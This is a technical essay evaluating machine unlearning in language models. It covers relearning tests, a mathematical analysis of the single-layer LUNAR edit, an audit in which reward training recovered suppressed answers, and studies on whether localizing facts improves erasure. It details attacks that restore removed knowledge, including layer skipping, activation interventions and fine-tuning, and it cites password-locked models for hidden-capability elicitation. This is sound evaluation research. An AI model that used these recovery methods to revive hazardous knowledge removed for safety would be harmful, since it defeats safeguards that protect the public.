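The first control is to test facts that the retraining data neither contains nor implies. Testers should check this carefully even when the facts are randomly generated, because Deeb and Roger's early data contained duplicate names. PISTOL's invented contracts are safer here than TOFU's biographies. Testers should also consider the form and direction of the questions, since Yoon and colleagues' results could change if the retraining questions went from birthplace to name.

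A retrained reference model should get exactly the same extra training. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes this comparison for knowledge-graph embeddings, which store facts as relations between vectors and are much simpler than language models. Its retraining data contains no forgotten fact, and it scores the result against a retrained model after the same update. If $A$ stands for accuracy on held-out facts after this extra training, the share of knowledge that unlearning failed to remove is roughly

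$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{reference}}}$$

Suppose the unlearned model reaches 70%, the original 80% and the reference 35%. The recovered share is (70 − 35)/(80 − 35), or 0.78. Dividing 70 by 80 would give 0.88, because it counts lucky guesses as recovered knowledge. For WMDP, where no reference exists, the tester can at least use questions with a known guessing rate and a model that clearly lacks the facts, as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays.

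General ability needs checking before and after retraining, because if it rises along with accuracy on the forgotten facts, part of the apparent recovery may be repair of general damage. A low recovery score can also mislead. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had gone through different kinds of unlearning on WMDP. The RMU model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy and the Adaptive RMU model regained 30. Models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, so measuring recovery alone would have made them look the most secure.

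The tester should also ask the model to answer in its own words. Hu and colleagues found that an RMU model easily regained its multiple-choice accuracy after retraining, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences about the same material. Retraining may have restored enough for the model to pick the right option, but not enough for it to produce the answer itself. The multiple-choice score alone would have overstated what a user could get from that model. Even a recognisable trace may matter, though, to someone asking a company to delete a record.

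These controls make evidence of recovery convincing, but a failure to recover the knowledge still depends on how hard the tester tried. Deeb and Roger tried several training settings and kept the best result for each model, which is a better estimate of what a determined attacker could recover than a single run. Their result still covers only the kind of training they used, in which the model sees the correct answers to other questions.

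## Can training find a way around a single edited layer?

Relearning tests usually train the model on correct answers. A tester can instead let the model generate its own answers and reward the correct ones, which strengthens any correct answers the model still occasionally produces. An informal audit posted online in 2026 used this approach on a model edited with LUNAR, the single-layer method that redirects activations towards those typical of unanswerable questions. LUNAR changes so little of the network that a tester can work out exactly what the edit does.

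### How LUNAR works

LUNAR retrains only the output matrix of one MLP layer, also called the down-projection matrix. The developer first collects reference prompts that the model declines to answer. These can be harmful requests or questions about things that don't exist, such as the rules of an imaginary sport. Let $a(x)$ be the residual stream after the chosen layer. The unlearning vector is the difference between its average on the reference prompts and its average on the forget set:

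$$r=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{ref}}}a(x)-\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}a(x)$$

Training then moves the stream by $r$ at every token of a forgotten question and tries to leave it unchanged on retained ones:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert a_\theta(x)-a'(x)\rVert^2,\qquad a'(x)=\begin{cases}a(x)+r & \text{forget set}\\ a(x) & \text{retain set}\end{cases}$$

Nothing before the edited matrix changes, so its inputs stay fixed and the task is ordinary linear regression. Put the MLP coefficients for each training token in a row of a matrix $H$, and the desired MLP outputs in the rows of $A$. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* gives the solution

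$$\hat W=(H^\top H+\lambda I)^{-1}H^\top A$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes the inversion possible. In practice the researchers use gradient descent, because inverting such a large matrix is slow. To choose the layer, they look for the one where the model's replies most resemble natural statements of ignorance and least resemble refusals about harm. For Llama-2-7B, this was layer 19.

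They tested the method on a PISTOL sales contract with 20 questions. The scores are shared wording with the true answers:

| Llama-2-7B model | Forgotten contract | Other contracts | Deviation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.341 | 1.000 | 34.1 |
| DPO | 0.200 | 0.890 | 22.8 |
| NPO | 0.380 | 0.882 | 39.8 |
| RMU | 0.575 | 0.885 | 58.6 |
| LUNAR | 0.007 | 0.922 | 7.8 |

The deviation score is $100\sqrt{F^2+(1-R)^2}$, where $F$ and $R$ are the overlaps on forgotten and retained material, and lower is meant to be better. LUNAR beats even the retrained reference because the score is best when $F$ is zero. PISTOL's names and addresses are random, but other answers are easy to guess, such as which party pays for shipping, so a model that never saw the contract still gets about a third of the wording right. LUNAR's model gets almost none of it right.

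### Why the change is nearly rank one

Let $W$ be the matrix before the edit, and let $e$ be a column with a 1 for every forget token and a 0 for every retain token. The desired outputs are the old ones plus $r$ wherever $e$ is 1, so $A=HW+e\,r^\top$. If the training tokens are varied enough for $\lambda$ to be zero, the solution becomes

$$\hat W=(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top(HW+e\,r^\top)=W+g\,r^\top,\qquad g=(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top e$$

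Every row of the change is a multiple of $r$, which is what it means for the change to have rank one. For a token with coefficients $h$, the layer's output moves by

$$(h\cdot g)\,r$$

The edit therefore consists of a detector, $g$, and a fixed vector that is added in proportion to the detector's output. An output of 0.9, for example, adds 90% of the vector. Training pushes the output towards 1 on forgotten questions and towards 0 on retained ones.

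Real training sets aren't varied enough for $\lambda$ to be zero. LUNAR trains on the forget questions and an equal number of retained ones, here 40 short questions for a matrix with about 11,000 inputs per token. With so few tokens, the formula with $\lambda$ would also erase the matrix's response to any input pattern missing from those questions, because the penalty pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their old values. Gradient descent avoids this by starting from $W$. The initial error on each token is either $-r$ or zero, so the first step adds a multiple of $r$ to every row. The remaining errors are still multiples of $r$, so every later step does the same. Plain gradient descent therefore keeps the change at exactly rank one, while optimizers that rescale each weight's step separately cause small deviations. The 2026 audit examined the weight change in an actual LUNAR model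 and found it close to rank one.

Because $r$ is the same for all 20 questions, it can't contain 20 different answers, and adding it doesn't delete the old contents of $W$. The other layers keep their original weights. LUNAR therefore suppresses the answers by design, regardless of how it scores on the forget set.

The measured activations fit this description. On forgotten questions, their average distance from the original model's activations was zero up to layer 18, 0.010 after layer 19 and 0.052 by layer 32. On retained questions, it never exceeded 0.001. The later layers enlarged the shift, so they show no sign of the self-repair that sometimes follows when a component is deleted.

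### LUNAR's own robustness tests

Someone with the weights could skip an edited layer and let the rest of the network answer. As a defence, the researchers offer a variant that edits several of the best-scoring layers, three of them in Llama-2-7B. They recommend a single layer only when attackers can't reach the weights. The several-layer variant gave these results on the forgotten contract, again as shared wording:

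| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.183 |
| Edited layers skipped | 0.117 | 0.180 | 0.150 | 0.115 | 0.100 |
| Vector subtracted | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.160 | 0.000 |
| 4-bit rounding | 0.167 | 0.123 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Paraphrased questions | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.032 |

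All these scores are low, but some of the attacks also damaged the model, so their failure is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. For example, after layer skipping, Llama-2-7B gave a company's address as "10-12" and an interest rate as a string of eight 2s.

Subtracting the vector $r$ recovered almost nothing, although it should have been a direct reversal. The researchers suggest that individual facts occupy very precise places in activation space, and that training never moves a question by exactly $r$, so subtracting $r$ misses the original place. When they estimated the vector from the unlearned model, as an attacker who knew the questions might, the overlap was still only 0.025.

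The simpler explanation for the resistance to rounding is that LUNAR makes large changes to one matrix, which cross rounding boundaries that small changes don't. Its learning rate is 500 times the one used for gradient ascent on the same task.

A logit lens test adds little evidence that the model forgot the contract. The lens showed only unrelated tokens at layers 18 and 19, which the researchers took as a sign that the contract was unrecoverable there. But layer 18 comes before the edit, so its activations are the same as the original model's. Since the lens can't read the answer there even in a model that knows it, its failure at layer 19 isn't evidence of forgetting.

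*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with LUNAR, reports less favourable results for LUNAR. On Llama-3.1-8B with ten TOFU authors to forget, LUNAR's forget quality averaged 0.54 but varied widely over three runs (a standard deviation of 0.41). It fell to 0.34 with paraphrased questions and 0.45 after 4-bit rounding. On PISTOL with Llama-2-7B, it was 0.08. Part of the shortfall is probably because the LUNAR model refuses questions where the retrained reference model would guess. The LUNAR model also leaked some of the information it was meant to forget. For example, when asked for the full name of an author born in Tokyo, it answered that he was named Takashi, and the correct answer was Takashi Nakamura.

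### Training with rewards

None of LUNAR's own tests retrained the model. The 2026 audit did, using GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. For each question, the model samples a group of answers, and a checker gives each one a reward $R_i$, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) gives the standard way to turn these rewards into a training signal:

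$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive value more probable and the others less probable. If one answer in a group of 16 is right, its value is about 3.9 and the value of each wrong answer is about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are identical, so the question contributes nothing to training.

GRPO can therefore strengthen only what the model already samples. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) makes this precise for training that also penalises distance from the starting model. If $q$ is that model's distribution over answers and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the ideal result is

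$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto q(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

This multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Raising its probability from 5% to 60% means multiplying the odds by 28.5, but an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. A real network shares its weights between questions, so rewards on one question may change the answers to others.

Earlier research supports using rewards to look for hidden abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models trained to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often brought the skills back without the password. When the researchers could judge answers but not demonstrate good ones, reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably.

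### What the audit found

The auditor applied LUNAR to a single layer of Llama-2-7B, layer 22, and had the model forget PISTOL material. The LUNAR researchers had chosen layer 19. The reward came from comparing the wording of each sampled answer with the true answer.

| Test on the forget set | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One sample per question | about 5% |
| At least one right in 16 samples | about 30% |
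| One sample, after five passes of reward training | 60% |
| One sample, with an activation intervention built without the original weights | 45% |
| One sample, with an intervention built from both sets of weights | 100% |

The second row is leak@k with $k=16$. Comparing it with the first row reveals something about how the leaks were distributed. If every question leaked 5% of the time, the share with at least one right answer in 16 independent samples would be

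$$1-0.95^{16}\approx 0.56$$

The observed 30% is much lower, so the leaks must cluster in some questions. For example, the numbers would fit if about a third of the questions leaked 16% of the time and the rest never did. GRPO would then have nothing to reward at first in a group of 16 samples for any of the questions that never leaked.

Even so, the single-sample rate rose to 60%, twice the share of questions that had leaked in 16 samples. Rewards on the leaky questions may have weakened LUNAR's vector for every question, since they all share it. Or refusals may have become rarer over the five passes, giving the model more chances to guess and have a checker confirm the guesses that happened to be right.

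The auditor also reported that training had changed the weights mostly in layers before the edited one, and had not simply reversed the edit. The auditor concluded that the model had learned to produce the answers without triggering the redirection.

### Recovery or new learning

The rewards came from the true answers, and the auditor mentions no held-out questions, so the 60% is apparently a score on the questions the model was trained on. A reward carries less information than a demonstration because it only marks a guess as good or bad. Rewards can therefore teach a model which of several likely numbers is right, but not an address like 941 Tncnje Way, which it would almost never sample by chance.

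Many PISTOL answers could be guessed. In the sales contract printed in full in the LUNAR paper, three of the 20 answers are random addresses and one is a date, but by a rough count 12 (60%) are small round figures, a choice between buyer and seller, or ordinary items such as T-shirts and the State of New York. If the audited contract was similar, the model could in principle have reached its final score without recalling anything.

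The retrained reference's overlap of 0.341 on its contract is another reason for caution. Overlap isn't the share of right answers, but it suggests that a LUNAR model could improve a good deal just by guessing instead of refusing. Reward training might raise the reference's score too, but the audit doesn't include that comparison. The reward could also be misleading. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) found that when developers use GRPO for unlearning, a reward can improve some behaviours while pushing the model towards new shortcuts. The auditor's examples after training included answers that were only partly right, which a threshold on shared wording may accept.

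The activation interventions are better evidence that the knowledge survived. The 100% result came from cancelling the edit along a single direction. One direction could not have supplied the answers, so the unlearned weights must still have held them, as in the similar test on RMU. The attack behind the 45% result is a more realistic threat because it did not need the original weights, but its success depended heavily on tuning, and some of the correct answers may have been guesses. The result also conflicts with the LUNAR researchers' own attempt to estimate the vector from the unlearned model, which recovered almost nothing. The two tests used different layers and possibly different numbers of edited layers, and nobody has explained why their results differ.

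### Which route the answers took

Suppression leaves open how reward training brought the answers back. An alternative pathway, strictly speaking, would deliver the answer without depending on the edited layer. The rank-one formula suggests other possibilities:

| What training may have done | Does the edited layer still add its vector? | Is this an alternative pathway? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the layer's inputs so that the detector stays quiet | No | No, the answer may still run through the layer |
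| Written an opposing vector in earlier layers | Yes | No, the two vectors cancel out |
| Carried the answer in a form that the vector doesn't disturb | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the model which guesses are right | Either | No, the old fact plays no part |

All four could involve weight changes in the early layers. The detector's reading is $h\cdot g$, and earlier layers determine $h$. If changes to those layers lowered the reading from 1 to 0.1, only a tenth of the vector would remain, and the original weights in later layers could produce the answer as before. This would be the smallest change needed, and it is closer to keeping the detector from triggering than to learning another route to the answer.

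The location of the weight changes is weak evidence. About two thirds of Llama-2-7B's layers come before layer 22, and the edited matrix holds only about 0.7% of the model's weights. Changes spread evenly across the model would therefore also fall mostly before layer 22, with little in the edited matrix. The auditor gives no percentages to compare with these figures.

GRPO also changes models unevenly when there is no edit to avoid. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far each weight matrix moved, relative to its size, in several unedited models. The changes depended on the task, the architecture, the type of matrix and the depth of the layer. Training on maths problems moved the weights much more than training on science questions or code. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) looked at activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that they changed most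 around layer 12, in the middle of the network, while early and late layers stayed fairly stable. Evidence that training had bypassed LUNAR's edit would have to be a pattern of changes that doesn't appear when an unedited model gets similar training.

Also, nobody has replicated the audit. It used synthetic facts learned by fine-tuning, and real knowledge may be spread over more of the network. It didn't test the several-layer variant, which the auditor acknowledges could be much harder to get past.

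### An experiment that would settle it

The controls for an ordinary relearning test apply here too. A tester could use LUNAR to remove several contracts from a model, train the model with rewards on some of the questions about them, and then ask held-out questions whose answers are random strings. The retrained reference model would get the same reward training.

To find the route, the tester would then measure how much of the vector $r$ the edited layer still adds on those held-out questions. If it adds almost none, the tester can add the vector back at full strength while the model runs. If the answers then disappear again, training had mainly worked by keeping the detector from activating. If they remain, the model has a way of answering that works despite the redirection. The audit recorded only where the weights changed, so the tester could also test what those changes do. This would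 mean returning the upstream layers to their weights from before the reward training, then doing the same with the downstream layers, to see which changes the recovery depends on.

A grafting experiment by Kim and colleagues offers a way to find where a model forms its answer. They used two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on all the TOFU authors and a reference retrained without ten of them. While the reference processed a question about a missing author, they replaced its residual stream at the last position, at one layer, with the other model's. The reference predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly on its own and 100% with the graft. A perfect score is expected from a graft near the last layer, where the answer is already complete. The earliest layer from which grafting kept working is more informative, and it varied widely between tokens.

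When an edit is made at one fixed layer, some answers will already be complete by that layer, so the edit can only mask them. Others form later, and Kim and colleagues argue that the remaining layers can still recover an answer when the edit comes too early. These differences in timing might explain why leaks in the audit clustered in certain questions, though the auditor didn't test this.

For LUNAR, the tester would take activations from just before and just after the edited layer, both before and after reward training, and graft them into the reference. The reference can't look up the contract on its own, so any address it then produces must come from the grafted activations. If activations from before the edited layer produce the address even without reward training, the unlearned model was already forming the answer in earlier layers and the edit only hid it. If they produce it only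 after reward training, then training moved the step that forms the answer to earlier layers, which would be good evidence of a new route. Running the same tests on the three-layer variant would show whether extra edits block that route or only add detectors that training must keep from firing.

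## Does it help to edit the place where the fact is stored?

If a model stores a fact in a few identifiable layers, editing those layers should remove it with little damage to other knowledge and leave nothing for retraining to restore. Similar reasoning guided the choice of which MLP layers to edit in ROME and MEMIT. Researchers disagree about whether knowing where a fact is stored leads to better edits, partly because they measure success in different ways.

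### Tracing a fact and choosing a layer

ROME's developers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The tester runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and records the activations. Adding random noise to the starting vectors of the name then cuts the probability of "Seattle", in this example from 0.923 to 0.001. The tester repeats the noisy run many times, each time copying in the original activations at one position and a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

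$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

On average, this effect was largest in fairly early MLP layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the effect also identifies the best layer to edit for an individual fact. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at nine layers, one at a time. They scored each edit by how far it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. Many facts traced to layers that ROME and MEMIT don't normally edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

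At layer 6, the layer ROME is usually applied to in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing had located there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so these figures left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning and several other editing goals. Across those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing also added little when the goal was erasure, which means lowering the true answer's probability without supplying a new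 answer. It added the most when the goal was to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the name, which is very close to the tracing procedure itself.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several other layers add to the residual stream. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, editing a layer that doesn't hold the fact can still change the model's answer. Editing success is then a poor guide for unlearning, because the original fact may survive in the unedited layers. Patil and colleagues, for example, could still extract some deleted facts from the middle layers of models edited with ROME. Hase and colleagues didn't try to recover the old answers, so their experiment doesn't show whether editing the traced layer would have removed more of the fact.

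### Output tracing and fact lookup

Guo and colleagues accept this result but argue that it applies to one kind of localization. They call causal tracing and similar methods output tracing, because these methods rank components by their effect on the final answer. Components that extract attributes affect the answer strongly and directly, and many facts share them. Editing these components can stop the model from giving the answer while the early MLP layers still write the fact into the residual stream. Fact-lookup localization instead selects the MLP layers that write the fact there.

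For athletes, probes located the lookup stage in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. These probes need a small set of possible answers, so for CounterFact the researchers used path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another. They first found the attention heads and MLP layers that act directly on the answer's logit, and treated these as the extraction stage. They then treated the MLP layers that influence the answer through that stage as the lookup stage.

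The two approaches partly overlap. In one CounterFact task, attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, selected components containing 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing selected 30% of the extraction weights and 36% of the lookup weights, so it finds both kinds of component.

After choosing the components, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only those. In one experiment, they made the models unlearn that a group of athletes played basketball while keeping the other athletes' sports. They then asked about the same athletes with four sports as options. The scores are shares of basketball players for whom the model still gave the right answer, and the last column is general knowledge:

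| Components trained | Usual prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 0.602 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.611 |
| Fact lookup | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.613 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.612 |
| All MLP layers | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.606 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.595 |

The first row clearly shows suppression, because the model never answered "basketball" to the usual prompt but selected it from a list three times out of four. Fact lookup did far better than either kind of output tracing. Its lead over training the whole model is much smaller, and both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so this gap doesn't show that the fact-lookup edit removed more.

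The main sports experiment replaced the correct sport of 16 or 64 athletes with a false one. On multiple-choice questions, models with fact-lookup edits chose the false sport over 40 percentage points more often than models with other localized edits. With the other methods, the false sport hardly carried over to the multiple-choice format.

### What returned after retraining

For a stricter test, Guo and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's design. They retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the held-out sports after output-tracing edits, compared with about 20% after fact-lookup edits.

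The original athletes played one of three sports, so a model that had lost the information and guessed evenly would be right about a third of the time. A score of 20% is below that, which suggests that the false sport was still influencing the answers after retraining. The 63% score is therefore good evidence that output-tracing edits left knowledge behind, but we can't tell from the 20% score how much of the original knowledge the fact-lookup edits erased.

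The advantage also depends on what fact lookup edits are compared with. The researchers tested edits to the whole model, to all the MLP layers and to randomly chosen components, and described these as "competitive" with fact lookup on the same test. Much of the benefit may come from not concentrating the edit on extraction components, which a developer could do without locating anything.

Only this task could show a difference between the methods. In another, the researchers edited the models to say that every basketball player plays golf. Retraining on half of the players brought back 100% accuracy on the rest after every kind of edit. But the retraining data teaches a rule that also covers the other half, that players who now seem to play golf really play basketball, so the recovery isn't evidence of leftover knowledge. On the CounterFact tasks, no edited model regained more than 7% accuracy.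 The retraining ran for only 20 steps, on at most 32 facts with little in common, so it may have been too weak to recover anything.

Guo and colleagues also trained probes on athletes whose sports they hadn't changed and applied them to the edited athletes. The probes recovered the original sport almost every time in some early layers after output-tracing edits, and least often after fact-lookup edits. Part of this difference arises because an edit that changes only later layers leaves the earlier activations exactly as they were, so a probe there will give the same result as before. Edits to all the MLP layers are a fairer comparison because they can change the early activations too. Fact-lookup edits did better than these in Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, but about equally well in Gemma-2-9B.

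Another test optimised a few vectors at the end of the prompt to recover the true sports of half the athletes, then used the same vectors on the other half. The vectors mostly failed, except on Gemma-2-9B, where they recovered over 60% of the sports after output-tracing edits but under 40% after edits to the fact-lookup layers, all MLP layers or the whole model.

These experiments are evidence against choosing which components to edit by their effect on the output. They are weaker evidence that a developer must find the lookup layers, because less targeted edits often worked nearly as well.

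### Editing the right vectors or random ones

Guo and colleagues had to estimate where the models stored each fact. If an edit fails, the estimate could be wrong, or knowing the location may not help. To separate these explanations, Lee, Hwang and colleagues trained models to store facts in value vectors chosen in advance (*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, 2025).

Their main measure uses extraction strength, which is high when a tester needs to supply only a little of the true answer before the model completes the rest. They unlearned a model, then mixed its weights with the original's in 21 proportions to vary the amount of forgetting. Plotting forgetting against retention gives a curve, and a larger area under it means a better balance between the two. This avoids comparing a model that one method made forget a lot with a model that another method made forget little.

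The first test, on TOFU, used NPO to edit the 10% of value vectors ranked highest by each of three existing localization methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits scored between 0.491 and 0.525, while edits to a random 10% scored 0.529. In OLMo2-7B, the localized edits scored between 0.508 and 0.542, while the random edits scored 0.582.

In the controlled experiment, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the TOFU authors it should remember, using all its weights. This model served as the reference. They picked 10% of its value vectors at random and trained only those on the authors it would later forget. Finally, they ran the same unlearning method either on those vectors (the "oracle" edit) or on a different random 10%. The table gives the areas for Llama, averaged over five random choices:

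| Unlearning method | Other random vectors | Oracle | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.61 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.71 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.66 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.37 |

The results were similar for OLMo and for a second measure, TOFU's forget quality when general utility has fallen to 95% of its original level. All 16 p-values were above 0.3. Five runs per condition may be too few to detect a modest difference, but the averages were very close. A smaller experiment with NPO on invented personal records also found no significant difference (0.473 for random vectors and 0.482 for the oracle).

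The training objectives depend only on the final output, so they leave open how the chosen vectors should change. To test whether this mattered, Lee and colleagues also trained each MLP layer's output to match the reference model's. Editing the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as editing the right ones. They conclude that changing any of several sets of weights may reach the goal of unlearning.

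This conclusion needs care because the random condition left the vectors trained on the forgotten authors unchanged, so everything the model had learned about those authors was still in its weights. The edit must have suppressed that knowledge by changing other weights. The equal scores therefore show that output measures reveal little about whether knowledge has been removed. When Deeb and Roger used a similar arrangement with birthdays, retraining quickly brought the facts back. Lee and colleagues didn't test relearning, so we don't know whether their oracle edits would have lasted longer than the random ones.

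Their edits were also far from complete, and every edited model was still easy to tell apart from the reference. When utility had fallen to 95%, the best average forget quality was −8.56 on a logarithmic scale, where a value near zero would mean that the edited model was indistinguishable from the reference.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also found that where a fact is stored was a poor guide to where to edit. They planted invented facts in known parts of Qwen2.5-7B, then tried to remove them with NPO edits to either a low-rank adapter or the model's main weights. Their localization score identified almost perfectly where the facts were stored (0.981, where 0.5 is chance). But that location was the better place to edit for only 17 of 36 facts. The adapter was the better place for 35 of the 36, so its advantage hardly depended on where the fact was stored.

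On a version of TOFU, Qian and colleagues also compared ten ways of choosing about six million weights to edit. Random choice did better than seven of the other nine under both training objectives they used, NPO and SimNPO. Their own method chooses weights by predicting how the planned update would affect the material to be forgotten and the material to be retained. The sets it chose for NPO and SimNPO shared only about a quarter of their weights, which suggests that the best place to edit depends on the training objective as well as the fact. But they too measured the trade-off between forgetting and collateral damage, and didn't try to recover the knowledge.

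### Facts planted in a known set of weights

LACUNA, a testbed by Boglioni and colleagues, adds a recovery test to this kind of experiment. It uses 1,200 invented people with details such as an email address, phone number, driver's licence number and birth city. The researchers divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights, with no overlap. Training on text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while the ordinary text mixed in throughout could change all the weights. The model is meant to forget the people in three of the groups and remember those in the other three.

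LACUNA scores each weight by how strongly unlearning changed it or reversed what it had learned. Its localization measure is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups scores higher than one from elsewhere. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers tested AlphaEdit, SimNPO and MemFlex, which restricts the edit to modules where the gradients for forgotten and retained data differ. They also built an oracle, which applies gradient difference only to the weights that learned the forgotten people. These are the results for email addresses in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model:

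| Method | Localization | Forgotten addresses, tokens right | Retained details, tokens right | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |

The oracle could change only the right weights, so its high localization score is unsurprising and less informative than its other scores. In the seven-billion-parameter model, it also did far less general damage than SimNPO, lowering MMLU by at most 1.5 points, while SimNPO lowered it by 25 to 31 points depending on the kind of detail.

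There is a simple reason why the other methods scored so close to chance. Take a layer that computes $y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$. For each token, the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\,x_j$$

The gradient for a weight depends on its row and column, not on whether that weight was used to learn the fact. LACUNA's groups of weights are scattered at random over the rows and columns, so there is almost no reason for gradient-based unlearning to change them more than other weights. The same method might do better on facts that a model learned using all its weights, because those original changes would also have followed the rows and columns. A score of 0.515 is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary facts than it first appears.

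To test recovery, Boglioni and colleagues briefly retrained the last two layers on details of other people. The model had already memorised these details, but they were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. The researchers then prompted the model 200 times about each of 100 forgotten people and counted those whose details leaked at least once. For email addresses, MemFlex and AlphaEdit models leaked heavily, SimNPO models leaked less and oracle models leaked least.

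AlphaEdit's leakage is weak evidence about recovery, because the model still got 63.2% of the tokens in the forgotten addresses right before any retraining. The comparison between SimNPO and the oracle is more useful, though SimNPO also started from less complete forgetting. Email addresses are also fairly predictable, and 200 attempts give a model many chances to guess one. The researchers didn't report how often a model that had never seen these people would succeed.

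The numerical details fit this pattern less well. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the test as well as the oracle did, even though its localization scores were only about 0.51 to 0.52. The MemFlex version of the larger model leaked no phone numbers, despite a localization score of 0.500. An edit can therefore pass this test without targeting the right weights. The SimNPO and oracle models also leaked the licence numbers of the same people. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that some details may be harder to forget, although few people's numbers leaked from either model.

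The recovery test was also fairly mild because it retrained only the last two layers. Those layers contain none of the weights in the six groups, so retraining them could repair only how the model reads out a detail. Retraining the whole model might bring back more. The larger model leaked much less than the smaller one, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten more or the test was too weak for it.

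### How far the two planting experiments disagree

Lee and colleagues found that editing the right weights made no difference, while Boglioni and colleagues found that it gave the best results. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit chosen | Whole value vectors | Individual weights |
| Share chosen for the forgotten facts | 10% of value vectors | 15% of eligible weights, in three groups |
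| Retained facts | Learned earlier, using all weights | Learned in separate weights |
| Oracle compared with | The same method on random vectors | Different methods on other weights |
| Main evidence | Balance of forgetting and retention | Leakage after brief retraining |

The last row resolves much of the conflict. Two edits can produce the same answers at first but respond differently to retraining, because one changed the stored fact and the other only blocked access to it. Lee and colleagues measured the answers immediately after editing, but not the response to retraining.

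A disagreement remains over the balance of forgetting and retention, since the LACUNA oracle did better there too. But the oracle used gradient difference, while the strongest competing method used SimNPO with different settings. The oracle's advantage could come from the choice of weights, the objective or changing only 15% of the weights. Running gradient difference on another random 15% would separate these explanations. Lee and colleagues used this control, but Boglioni and colleagues don't report it. If both experiments included it and then retrained the edited models, their results would be directly comparable.

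It probably also matters how separate the forgotten facts are from the retained ones. In the TOFU experiment, the model had already used the chosen value vectors to learn the authors it should remember, so an oracle edit could damage its knowledge of them as well. In LACUNA, facts about the retained people were stored in other weights. LACUNA's forget and retain sets also always contained different kinds of detail, such as email addresses in one and phone numbers in the other. Boglioni and colleagues chose this arrangement because some methods unlearned poorly when both sets contained the same kind. However, it lets a method succeed by suppressing email addresses in general, which retraining on other people's details could easily undo.

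Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the effect of separation more directly. They trained six small models on Wikipedia and varied the share of training, from none to all, in which biology articles could change only a small set of weights. A larger share made the models' activations on biology differ more from those on other subjects. They then unlearned biology using methods that had no information about where it was stored. With both weighted gradient ascent and RMU, the best-separated models lost only about a quarter as much performance on retained text as the least separated one, for the same amount of forgetting. With a third method, the drop in performance was 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped.

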